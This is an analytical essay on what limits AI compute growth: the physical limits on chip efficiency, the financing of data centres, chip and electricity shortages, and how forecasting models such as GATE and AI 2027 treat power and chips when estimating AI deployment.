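That gap is a poor guide to how much energy AI could save in practice, because it counts only the information in the finished token and not the computation needed to choose it. Litowitz and colleagues note that a token takes on the order of a trillion operations. Ho and colleagues estimate that even a very simple 4-bit operation requires switching about 30 transistors. If each switch released only the Landauer minimum, a trillion such operations would need about 9 × 10^-8 joules. That would reduce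 the gap from a factor of 5 × 10^19 to a factor of 20 million.

Real transistors can't run at the Landauer minimum. At such low energies, thermal noise would keep flipping them, so reliable switching takes 10 to 100 times the minimum. Chips also use energy to charge the wires between transistors, probably more than they use for switching.

Ho and colleagues combined these energy requirements to estimate a limit for CMOS, the technology behind nearly all of today's chips. They gave each quantity a range, such as 30 to 3,000 switches per operation, and drew thousands of random combinations. Their middle estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, which is about 200 times as efficient as an H100 after adjusting for precision. The estimate is uncertain by roughly a factor of five in either direction, so the possible improvement over an H100 could be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

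If efficiency improves by 30–40% a year, chips would reach 200 times the H100's efficiency in 16 to 20 years, around 2040. The newer GB300 is not obviously closer to the limit, since its peak of 10^13 four-bit operations per joule is still about 470 times below it. The adjustment for the H100 assumes that halving the number of bits cuts the energy per operation to a quarter, but actual chips save less than that.

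More recent papers differ on how much of this room today's technology can use. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the minimum for reliable switching at 4 × 10^-19 joules, within the range Ho and colleagues used. But it predicts that cutting energy 100- to 10,000-fold below today's systems will require devices beyond ordinary digital CMOS. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a floor of about 10^-13 joules per operation and argues that progress is already flattening. A GB300 already reaches that figure at four-bit precision, so the figure can't be a hard floor for AI arithmetic.

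Memory could slow progress well before transistors reach their limit. Ho and colleagues base the optimistic end of their range on the short wires inside an arithmetic unit, but they also report, from a survey of current hardware, that fetching one bit from memory takes about 5 × 10^-12 joules. Loading an 8-bit weight therefore takes more than 250 times as much energy as a 16-bit operation. Batching reduces the energy used to load weights, but not the energy used to load an agent's long KV cache.

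The physical limit applies only to operations per joule. Better models could keep reducing the number of operations a task needs after chips stop improving, and no one has established a minimum for that number. Chips contribute a factor of only about 1.3 to 1.4 to the annual savings, so a shortage of new ideas for models and software would slow efficiency gains long before chips reached that limit.

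If chips become much cheaper, electricity will make up a larger share of the cost of computing. In 2023, an H100 sold for about $30,000, and Ho and colleagues calculated that running it for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses their limit on energy efficiency to cap the amount of computing a dollar can ever buy, at about 100,000 times its starting value. The cap assumes electricity at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. It would be a tenth as high at the 10 cents that Ho and colleagues used for American industry.

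## Which limit binds first: money, chips or electricity?

In late 2026, the largest American cloud companies were waiting mainly for finished buildings with power. Chips were scarce too, and could easily become the main limit once those buildings open. Smaller companies were more likely to run short of money. Electricity makes up only about 5–16% of the yearly cost of an AI data centre, depending on the assumptions, so companies will pay well above the usual price for it to avoid a delay.

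### The case for money

One writer in the LessWrong exchange argued that revenue would limit AI companies before power did. A 1 GW data centre costs about $50 billion to build, or $10–12 billion a year to use. At that rate, 100 GW would cost at least $1 trillion a year. The writer thought the AI business couldn't support that, even if developers could build that much in a few years.

Other estimates support these costs. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also puts the cost of a gigawatt at up to $50 billion, according to The Information. Epoch AI estimates that a typical 1 GW site in the United States costs $8.5 billion a year, or $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

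Revenue was well short of these costs in early 2026. Customers were spending about $120 billion a year on generative AI, enough to pay for 10 to 12 GW if AI companies spent all of it on computing. But the world's AI data centres could draw about 30 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Some of that capacity earned money in other ways, for example by improving search and advertising. Investors and the technology companies' older businesses paid for much of the rest.

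Investors will cover such a gap as long as they expect revenue to grow. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. If the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, by the end of 2027 it would reach the $1 trillion that Li and Bye calculated, which is roughly the yearly cost of 100 GW. The LessWrong argument therefore depends on that growth slowing.

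Anthropic's expansion is a good test of how far investors will spend ahead of revenue. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), lenders have committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips and $15.2 billion for five data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity. Chips and data centres together therefore come to at most about $45 billion per gigawatt. A company created for the deal buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments repay the lenders.

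Broadcom, which supplies the chips with Google, has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the supported debt pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion, which has no such support and would be repaid last, pays 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. That seems right for now, but the arrangement relies on suppliers whose sales depend on AI. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, they would lose revenue at the same time as they had to cover their customers' debts.

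The cloud companies are also spending more than they earn. The Decoder reports that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has been growing about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations has been growing 23%. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was minus $42.4 billion over the year to September 2026, according to *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026). Amazon still plans to spend $220 billion in 2026 and expects to spend more in 2027.

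Smaller cloud companies have less room to do this. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations* reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, paid $846 million in interest in a single quarter. The net debt of a competitor, IREN, rose from $216 million to $4.43 billion. The Information calls capital the main bottleneck in an article about a panel of executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, and that may well be true for companies like these.

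### The case for chips

The argument that chips bind first starts from Epoch AI's estimate that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year while the capacity to serve them grows 3.4-fold. Memory makers have already sold much of their output for 2027. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, says demand for its AI systems exceeds supply, and Coherent, which makes optical parts for data centres, has filled nearly all its capacity for 2027, according to Fakti.bg.

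Chip orders show that customers want chips, but not that they will have data centres with enough power to run them. Sam Altman has warned that several chipmakers may be planning around the same purchases by OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others, which can open only so many data centres. Buyers usually benefit when suppliers build too much, so his warning is hard to dismiss as a bargaining tactic. If he is right, chips could become plentiful while data centres with power remain scarce.

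### The case for electricity

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that he might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", according to Tom's Hardware. He said he had no shortage of chips but could not finish buildings near a source of power quickly enough.

A year later, Amazon had the same problem. It expected about $5 billion of Nvidia server racks in August 2026 and about $3 billion every month after that. Singh, citing Business Insider's report on internal emails, says Amazon put some of the racks in warehouses because its data centres lacked the power to run them.

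But Amazon had chosen to take the racks early because Nvidia's chips were hard to get, so the full warehouses are evidence of a chip shortage as well as a power shortage. The whole August delivery also came to only about 2% of Amazon's planned capital spending for the year.

Microsoft's recent results are stronger evidence that money wasn't the limit. The company spent $45.2 billion between July and September 2026, less than the $50 billion it had forecast, because outside companies delivered computing capacity late, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*.

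ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* describes some likely causes of construction delays at Microsoft's data-centre partners. Satellite images from October showed that one of IREN's Texas sites still had no backup generators or cooling systems. In New Jersey, the developer of a site for Nebius had trouble getting permits for its generators and then for the fuel cells it wanted to use instead. Microsoft cut back a deal with another supplier, Nscale, because of delays in getting power. Across the industry, 30–50% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2026 may open in 2027 or later.

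DIGITIMES published *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers* in June 2026, after two industry events in Taiwan where the main concern was whether electricity could arrive on time. The delays at Microsoft's suppliers only partly support that conclusion, because a site without cooling would have to wait even with a good grid connection. Data-centre operators also complain about a lack of skilled workers (Stan, 2026, *Data centre firms say the AI bottleneck is now power and labour*). The shortage is of finished buildings with power, and electricity is only one part of that.

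### Comparing the limits in gigawatts

Singh reports that Morgan Stanley estimates American data-centre developers will have 32 GW less power than they need through 2028, a shortfall of 34%. That implies they need about 94 GW and will have about 62 GW. If the estimate covers the three years from 2026 to 2028, we can compare it with the other limits.

| Limit | Basis | GW over three years |
|---|---|---|
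| Power in the United States | Morgan Stanley's estimate | 62 |
| Money at the largest cloud companies | $3.1 trillion of capital spending at $50 billion per GW | 62 |
| Memory for the whole world | 25 GW of AI servers a year, plus 14–30% for cooling and other equipment | 85–98 |

The spending figure adds up actual and forecast amounts from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The memory figure extends a ceiling to 2028, though the IEA's sources gave it only through 2027. The rows also cover different places, and cloud companies spend some money on things other than AI. Still, the limits are close enough that if one were loosened, another would soon bind.

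The table also suggests that the power shortfall may be smaller than it appears. American developers would need the full 94 GW only if they got nearly all the AI servers that the world's memory makers could equip. If the United States got half of the servers, in line with its share of planned data-centre capacity, those servers would need 43 to 49 GW. That is well below the 62 GW that Morgan Stanley expects to be available, though other kinds of computing would need some of that power too.

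On these national totals, American developers would run out of chips before they ran out of power. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a secondhand summary of the views of Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, reports that he expects the United States to add about 20 GW of power a year without much trouble, and memory and logic chips to be the real limits. Amazon's stored racks are consistent with this, because chips and power can arrive in different places or at different times even when a country has enough of both.

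### Why delay matters more than price

Electricity for a data centre that draws 1 GW all year costs about $613 million at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 5–6% of the $10–12 billion it costs to use the site. Other assumptions give a higher share.

| Assumptions | Electricity per year | Total cost per year | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, constant use | $0.61 billion | $10–12 billion | 5–6% |
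| Epoch AI: 8.34 cents, 71% use, 14% overhead | $0.59 billion | $8.5 billion | 7% |
| $35 billion site paid off over three years | $1.3 billion | $13 billion | 10% |
| $35 billion site paid off over five years | $1.3 billion | $8.3 billion | 16% |

The last two rows leave out staff, maintenance and interest, so they overstate electricity's share somewhat.

Suppose a company can get power sooner by building its own gas plant, but the electricity costs 14 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 7. Over five years, it would pay about $3.1 billion extra. If it has already bought its chips and buildings, they cost $800–950 million a month even when idle, so the more expensive power is worth paying for as long as it lets the site open at least three or four months earlier.

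This is why AI companies can outbid most other customers for electricity, but outbidding them doesn't create more supply. If two developers want the last available gas turbine, the price rises and one still has to wait. Grid connections are even harder to buy, because utilities usually allocate them through a queue.

But a company can pay for a site that already has a connection, which makes former cryptocurrency mines attractive, according to Live Science. One mining company, Hut 8, signed a $7 billion data-centre lease in late 2025, and a Hut 8 site is among the five that lenders financed for Anthropic.

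### Is America's power problem overstated?

There is a good case that electricity will constrain AI in America less than most people think. Epoch AI examined this question in its December 2025 essay *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI, so companies can afford expensive ways to get it. AI uses only a few percent of America's electricity, compared with 12% for air conditioning, according to Epoch AI. CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* (2025) argues that the existing system can already power massive additions of data centres. Much of its capacity is unused outside peak hours, when data centres with flexible connections could use it.

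Solar power with batteries could also help supply the electricity. A chip that needs 1 kilowatt might cost $20,000. In Texas, running it almost around the clock would take about 5 kilowatts of panels and 18 kilowatt-hours of batteries. At 10 cents a watt, the panels would cost only $500. Batteries, installation and land would add a lot, but even a total of several thousand dollars would be much less than the price of the chip.

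The best reply is that all of these solutions take time. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* judges sources of electricity by "speed-to-power", or how soon a data centre can start using them. Utilities have to agree to flexible connections, and a 1 GW site would need about 5 GW of solar panels. Data centres' power needs have also been roughly doubling every year. If they used 3% of the country's electricity, three more doublings would take them to 24%, far more than spare capacity could cover for long.

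Amazon's and Microsoft's experience supports this reply. Both could afford to pay several times the usual price for electricity, and Nadella had described the problem a year earlier, yet both still had capacity waiting in autumn 2026. CSIS goes further and calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing, but this is the premise of its paper, not a finding. Electricity is a real problem for sites due to open in 2026 and 2027, but the evidence that it will limit the whole country for longer is much weaker, particularly while memory chips are in short supply.

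### Different limits in different places

In China, chips are the tighter limit. Fortune (2025) reported that Rui Ma, who runs the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI hubs in 2025 and found that people there considered energy a "solved problem". Data centres are also cheaper to build there, at about $6 million per megawatt compared with $10 million in the United States, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. That would save about $1.6 billion on a 400 MW data centre.

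The saving is small compared with the cost of hardware, which would be about $14 billion for a site of that size at the price of Anthropic's chips. American export controls also keep China from buying the best chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's chips has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. We can't tell from one site how far behind the whole country is, but it shows that ample electricity isn't enough to match the largest data centres.

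Power is a tighter limit in Europe and Japan. Supplying 30 GW of AI data centres would take about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. These countries could still host a few very large sites, though Stan reports that developers in Europe wait years for power.

The main limit can also change within a year or two. Microsoft expects some of its delayed capacity to arrive in the first half of 2027, and SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to be at its worst that year. If other delayed buildings open around the same time, cloud companies will need chips for them during the shortage, and chips could replace powered buildings as the main limit in the United States.

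Money may matter more from 2028. Analysts expect the largest cloud companies to spend $1.1 trillion in 2027 and about the same each year until 2030, according to Vanguard's figures. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for 22 to 24 GW a year, and the capacity built each year would stop growing even if chips and power became plentiful. But analysts' forecasts have been far too low before. Their forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

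### How to tell which limit binds

Some observations can help distinguish the limits.

| Observation | Limit it suggests | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies store chips they can't power | Powered buildings | Amazon kept some racks in warehouses |
| Powered buildings have no chips | Chips | Late sites for Microsoft lacked generators, cooling or permits instead |
| Rents for installed chips rise | Chips or powered buildings | Rents were rising in March, even for old chips |
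| Developers pay extra for quick power | Power | Developers turned to gas turbines and fuel cells |
| Lenders refuse loans or charge much more | Money | Lenders charged 8.5% on Anthropic's unsupported debt |

Chip rental prices are the easiest of these to misread. An installed chip comes with a building and electricity, so its rental price will rise if any of the three is scarce. Comparing that price with the price of a new chip that has no powered building to go in helps identify the cause. If power is the limit, companies should start reselling chips they can't install, and the price of new chips should fall relative to rental prices. If chips are the limit, owners of empty powered buildings should have to lower their rents to attract tenants.

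How much equipment is in storage, and for how long, also matters. Any company that installs billions of dollars of equipment a month will have some in storage. If Amazon's uninstalled equipment kept piling up for several quarters while its rental prices rose, that would be much better evidence of a power shortage than a few full warehouses in one autumn.

### What happens in a shortage

AI companies have to buy much of their computing capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the risk of losing money by buying too much or losing customers by buying too little. In April 2026, Anthropic had too little capacity, and paying customers were running into usage limits and outages.

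A company in this position can raise its prices. Epoch AI expects a shortage to make the largest models more expensive, since they need the most computing. Prices in 2026 are consistent with this, though other causes may have contributed. The average price in China nearly doubled, and Zhu found that the price of a given level of capability stopped falling in the first half of the year.

Raising the price of each token doesn't curb use by customers who pay a fixed monthly fee. A subscriber who uses a chatbot ten times as much pays the same but costs the company roughly ten times as much, an expert explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Companies therefore put usage limits mainly on subscriptions.

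Limiting use at busy times can help even if total daily use stays the same. Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a minute, and customers send 150 a minute during the day and 50 a minute at night. If a third of the daytime requests move to the night, the service can handle them all without new chips. Anthropic has lowered its quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times, according to Epoch AI. Shifting use this way works well for an agent that can run overnight, but not for someone who needs an answer in a meeting.

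Companies can also give people smaller models. ChatGPT's default setting chooses a model for each question, so a question about the weather needn't go to one that reasons for a long time. Anthropic has made Claude Sonnet, one of its smaller models, the default for its chatbot. Many users may hardly notice, because small models match what the largest ones could do a year or so earlier, though people with hard problems would notice more.

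Higher prices leave the largest models to the customers who gain most from them and can afford them. If a task costs $20, a company that saves $200 of an engineer's time will still pay, while someone planning a holiday probably won't. A student who would benefit greatly from a model might be unable to afford it, while a bank uses the same model for something trivial. A customer who reserved capacity years ago under a long-term contract can also keep using it for less valuable work.

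An AI developer can also free up capacity by cutting back its own research. If training takes 35% of its computing, moving half of that to inference would let it serve about 27% more customers within weeks or months. But this would leave less computing to develop its next models, so a developer that expects strong competition may prefer to keep its customers waiting.

Some of these measures were probably still necessary in late 2026. Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, grew 48% in a year even though some of its capacity arrived late. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says he already sees strong demand for AI computing through 2029. Both companies benefit if investors believe demand will stay strong, but they are also spending hundreds of billions of dollars on that assumption.

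## How do these limits change forecasts of AI deployment?

The IEA expects developers to add about 90 GW of AI data centres by 2030. Running only inference at full power, these data centres could complete 130 million to 1.2 billion workday-equivalents a day. Limits on chips and electricity therefore matter a great deal to forecasts in which AI does much of the world's work. They matter less to forecasts of when AI will first be able to do that work, because a research lab needs far fewer agents than the economy does.

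### From gigawatts to workdays

The conversion assumes that a workday-equivalent takes 10 million tokens, which is about what analysts' work with agents takes now. The energy per token is less certain. The hardware estimates give 0.65 joules for an agent's average token, while the price-based model from the Effective Altruism Forum implies about 6 joules.

| | At 0.65 joules per token | At 6 joules per token |
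|---|---|---|
| Energy per workday-equivalent | 1.8 kWh | 16.7 kWh |
| Workday-equivalents a day from 1 GW | 13 million | 1.4 million |
| Workday-equivalents a day from 90 GW | 1.2 billion | 130 million |

Real data centres would do less work than this. Because some sites will open late and some chips will sit idle, the IEA's projections imply that the new sites will draw only about 40 GW on average.

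AI companies also need electricity for research. According to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, training, experiments and inference each use roughly a third of AI's power. Other estimates put training at 30–40% in total, which would leave nearly twice as much for inference. Harder work would reduce the number of workdays further. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it.

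| Assumption | At 0.65 joules per token | At 6 joules per token |
|---|---|---|
| 90 GW, all for inference | 1.2 billion | 130 million |
| Average use of 40 GW | 530 million | 58 million |
| One-third for inference | 180 million | 19 million |
| 30 million tokens per workday | 59 million | 6 million |

Other changes would raise the totals. If computing per watt keeps improving by 40% a year, chips sold in 2030 will do nearly four times as much per watt as those sold in 2026. Caching could cut the energy per token to a fifth of the lower estimate. The calculation also leaves out existing data centres. The range is too wide to forecast employment, but it shows that 90 GW could support AI work on a very large scale, though it would not be enough for every scenario.

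Data centres run every day, while a full-time employee works about 250 days a year, so 1.2 billion workdays a day would equal the work of 1.75 billion full-time employees.

Electricity supply doesn't determine which tasks AI can do. For example, a lawyer's job might include drafting contracts, calming clients and appearing in court. More power could let AI draft more contracts, but it wouldn't enable AI to appear in court. *GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model of automation, separates the share of tasks that AI can do from the number of "digital workers" available for each task. A count of workers per gigawatt covers only the second.

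The count also doesn't measure how many people would lose work. A company might use a million workday-equivalents to check code that nobody would have paid a person to check, and the count includes failed attempts.

### How forecasting models treat power and chips

A forecaster can treat a scarce resource as a cap that no developer can exceed, or as a cost that rises as developers expand faster. The forecast depends heavily on this choice and on whether the limit applies to training or to everyday use.

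#### Epoch AI's study of training to 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) treats power and chips as limits on the largest training run. It examines whether developers could keep increasing the computing used for training about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run would take 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 probably took.

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for the 2030 run by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 27 MW of capacity. The 2030 run would use about 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower precision to double that gain, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW.

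Epoch AI then estimated how much power one company could get. It projected that American data centres would grow from 40 GW of capacity to 90 GW, with 30 GW of that for AI and the rest for other computing. A company with a third of the AI capacity could put 80% of its share, or about 8 GW, into a single training run. Epoch AI concluded that the 2030 run was feasible, and that power would limit larger runs before chips did.

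Epoch AI's estimate of 30 GW now looks too low. If half of the 90 GW that the IEA expects goes to the United States, in line with its share of planned data centres, the country will add 45 GW for AI alone. Epoch AI based its estimate on growth forecasts from utilities and analysts and called it arguably conservative. Caps of this kind depend on what developers were willing to pay for at the time of the forecast.

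A cap on one training run also doesn't directly cap use. A developer has to coordinate all the chips in a run, so it needs a few very large sites or fast links between sites, but it can serve customers from many smaller sites on different grids.

#### GATE and the cost of expanding quickly

*GATE* treats chips as a cost. When investors expand the stock of computing faster, each additional unit costs more, because chip factories and their suppliers take time to grow. The model's formula can be rearranged to give the average cost of new computing, relative to its cost when growth is very slow:

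cost multiple = ((a × g + 1)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × g)

Here g is the computing added in a year as a share of the existing stock, a sets the strength of the effect, and χ sets how sharply the cost rises. Purely for illustration, suppose a is 1 and χ is 3. Adding half the existing stock in a year would multiply the cost by about 1.6. Adding an amount equal to the stock would multiply it by 2.3, and adding twice the stock would multiply it by 4.3. An investor with enough money can still always buy more computing.

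Electricity has almost no effect in the GATE model for the foreseeable future. The model's only physical cap on computing comes from the heat that computers release. That cap is 2 × 10^38 operations a year, based on using 1% of the solar energy that reaches Earth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. The cap is about 300 million times higher than that, using GATE's figure for an H100.

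A user of Epoch AI's model can simulate a power shortage by making expansion more expensive. But a higher price doesn't represent delays well when a company has the money to expand. In autumn 2026, for example, Microsoft was waiting for buildings that it could easily afford. Epoch AI says the model is most useful for understanding general patterns and doesn't present its outputs as forecasts.

#### Davidson's gap between early and full automation

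GATE takes one of its main inputs, the "FLOP gap", from a 2023 model of AI takeoff by the researcher Tom Davidson. The gap is the increase in computing between when AI starts to affect the economy substantially and when it can do every task. Both points are measured in "effective" computing, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips.

Suppose the gap is a factor of 10,000. If computing for training grows fourfold a year and better algorithms double what it can do each year, effective computing grows eightfold a year and developers close the gap in 4.4 years. If a power shortage cuts the growth in computing from fourfold to twofold, closing the gap takes 6.6 years. The shortage lengthens the time by about half instead of doubling it because algorithms keep improving in this example.

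The gap does not account for limits on power or chips. Either limit could make the gap take longer to cross, but the delay depends on how quickly algorithms improve without more computing.

#### AI 2027 and its updates

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, predicts that AI will have superhuman coding ability in 2027. Chip production caps the computing available in the scenario. Its estimate of that supply comes from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which models how many AI chips manufacturers can produce given limits on wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory.

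Dean appears to calculate power needs from the chips. According to a reader's comment on a blog post by Friedman, the forecast is for 80 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2027, with 18% at the leading American company, which would need 5.4 GW. Friedman had estimated 70 GW by assuming the company had 100 million H100s at 700 watts each. Most of the difference comes from Friedman's higher chip count, and the rest from newer chips doing more computing per watt.

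The project's later updates mainly forecast when AI will reach particular capabilities. One milestone is the Automated Coder, which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

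The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gives dates that assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude slowdowns that companies or governments choose. It is less clear whether they also exclude a five-year wait for a grid connection, which is caused partly by engineering and partly by rules. The update also finds that events have moved 70–90% as fast as AI 2027 predicted. At that pace, something the scenario expected 30 months after publication would take 33 to 43 months.

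| Forecast | What it dates or measures | Power | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's scaling study | Largest training run by 2030 | Cap | Cap |
| GATE | Automation and economic growth | Distant heat cap only | Rising cost |
| Davidson's FLOP gap | Computing between early and full automation | Not in the gap itself | Not in the gap itself |
| AI 2027 | AI capabilities and research assistants | Calculated from chips | Cap |
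| AI Futures updates | AI capabilities | Matters through computing for research | Matters through computing for research |

Of these, only GATE simulates use across the whole economy, and it doesn't model grid connections. Kim and colleagues write that power systems may become a main constraint on computing, but their energy model also leaves out local grid limits. The IEA's 90 GW figure already allows for shortages of power equipment, so a forecaster who starts from it and subtracts those shortages would count them twice.

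### Why research needs fewer agents than the economy

AI 2027 predicts that a leading developer will have hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants by 2027. Suppose it has 300,000, each working around the clock and completing three workdays' worth of work a day. At 10 million tokens per workday, they would need 70–630 MW in total, or 1–12% of the 5.4 GW that the company reportedly has in the forecast.

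To do half of the world's work, AI would have to replace about 1.75 billion people. On the same assumptions about tokens and energy, that would take 90 to 830 GW, more than a thousand times as much power as the research assistants would need. An AI company could therefore have all the agents it wanted even if a shortage of inference kept AI out of most offices.

However, research may need many more tokens than analysts' work. At 100 million tokens per workday, the research assistants would need 0.7 to 6.3 GW, and the top of that range is more than the company's whole supply.

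Leading developers can also grow faster than the world's supply of chips for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. If their use grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise from a quarter to the whole in about three years. In practice they couldn't take all of it, so their growth would slow sooner. Epoch AI expects that OpenAI and Anthropic could increase their share quickly for a few years, after which further growth would require an economic transformation.

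So far, the largest projects seem to be growing faster than the industry as a whole. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the computing capacity of new chips sold worldwide has doubled every nine months. A few companies have kept building larger sites despite long queues for grid connections.

#### Experiments need chips too

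The best objection to treating AI research as cheap is that research agents have to test their ideas by training models, as well as read and write. If training and experiments take two-thirds of AI's power, the electricity for running the agents may be a small part of the cost of research.

How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Economists often describe inputs that partly replace each other with a formula like this one:

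research speed = (½ × thinking^ρ + ½ × experiments^ρ)^(1/ρ)

In this formula, thinking and experiments both start at 1, and a more negative ρ makes them harder to substitute for each other. Suppose an AI company gets unlimited thinking but no more chips for experiments. Research can then become at most twice as fast if ρ is −1, or 16 times as fast if ρ is −0.25. If ρ is zero or higher, the formula sets no maximum.

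These values are illustrative, and small changes in them can turn a modest speed-up into an enormous one. In both examples with a maximum, halving the computing available for experiments also halves the maximum. In those cases, a general power shortage would slow research even if the company had more than enough agents.

Good researchers can save computing power by finding bugs before a run starts, stopping failed runs early and testing ideas on small models. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, so developers still need some large experiments. Once agents have found an improvement, developers then have to train a model that uses it. The AI Futures Project, which expects rapid progress, changed its forecasting model in August 2026 to account for this step.

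Slow deployment could also reduce the money available for research. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The company needs customers, or investors who expect customers, to keep paying for that growth. If it can't serve more customers because it lacks chips or the electricity to run them, it will eventually have less to spend on research, unless higher prices make up the difference.

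The distinction between capability and deployment still holds, but mainly for the next few years and for developers that can protect their research computing. A shortage lasting into the 2030s would probably slow both.

### Could AI speed up the building of power plants and chip factories?

If AI made construction much faster, limits that look firm now might not last. Engineers could use AI to design substations, study grid connections and plan deliveries, and robots could do some of the building work. More data centres would then provide more AI to help build the next ones.

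GATE, a model in which AI raises economic output and investors put part of that output back into computing, gives this idea some support. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* lists as one of the model's main lessons that AI can accelerate growth more easily than Epoch AI had thought. But in GATE, enough computing automates manual work such as pouring concrete by the same rule as office work such as writing code, so the model is poor evidence about how fast anyone could build a power plant.

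Grid work can take much longer than building data centres or renewable power plants. Panorama's *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio*, an Italian magazine article about the IEA's outlook, gives two to three years for a data centre and about twice as long for a high-voltage line or substation. Grid expansion plans can take 10 to 15 years. Tom's Hardware reports that transmission work takes three to five times as long as building renewable power plants. A chip factory takes about two years to build, roughly the same as a data centre.

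Suppose a grid project takes six years, made up of one year of engineering studies, two years of permits and land purchases, two years of waiting for equipment and one year of construction. If AI made the studies instant and robots halved the construction time, the project would still take four and a half years. To save much more, AI would have to speed up permitting or shorten the wait for equipment.

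The wait for equipment could shrink a lot. Panorama reports that power transformers used to arrive in 6 to 12 months and now take 24 to 48. The wait grew because orders outgrew what the factories could produce, so more factories and workers would shorten it. Robots could help where skilled workers are scarce, but building them would first require other factories and components.

Permits are harder to speed up with technology. AI could help developers write applications and officials review them, but residents could also use it to write objections, and it would not shorten a 90-day public comment period set by law. Governments can change such laws. China's electricity supply is already growing several times as fast as America's without robot construction crews, so rules and institutions probably matter at least as much as building technology.

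Past growth rates also suggest caution. In Epoch AI's comparison of fast technological expansions, solar installations grew 1.5-fold a year between 2001 and 2010, and mobile phone use doubled each year from 1980 to 1987. At 1.5-fold a year, supply takes nearly six years to grow tenfold, which is about how much the world's token use has recently grown in one year.

Even very capable AI would take years to add much electricity. Epoch AI estimated that developers could greatly expand the power supply with gas or solar within three to five years of deciding to. If an Automated Coder arrived in mid-2028 and prompted such a decision, the new power would arrive between 2031 and 2033. AI would have to shorten that schedule substantially to affect deployment before 2030, and an AI system that only writes software could do little of the physical work. The possibility of faster construction therefore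 makes limits in the 2030s hard to predict, but it is unlikely to remove them this decade.

### Separating capability, first use and mass use

Forecasts often give one date for the arrival of some kind of AI, although three different events could deserve it.

| Event | Question to ask | What is most likely to delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can a system do the task reliably at any cost? | Research, training and experiments |
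| First use | Do some customers regularly pay for it? | Price, mistakes and liability |
| Mass use | Can most customers who would benefit get it at a price they will pay? | Powered chips, efficiency and slow adoption |

Capability may come well before the others because developers can spend far more on a demonstration than customers would spend on a task. *GATE* represents this with a trade-off between training and inference. In one of its examples, using 100 times as much inference on a task has the same effect as making the training run ten times as large. If training runs grow fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. A developer could therefore demonstrate an ability about 20 months before it had a model that could do the same task cheaply.

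Suppose that in mid-2028 a developer shows an agent that can reliably do a new kind of professional work but needs a billion tokens per workday. At the Forum model's price of $1.40 per million tokens, a day's work would cost $1,400. A few customers might pay that for urgent engineering or legal work. If the price then fell fourfold in a year, a day would cost $350, which many more employers could justify.

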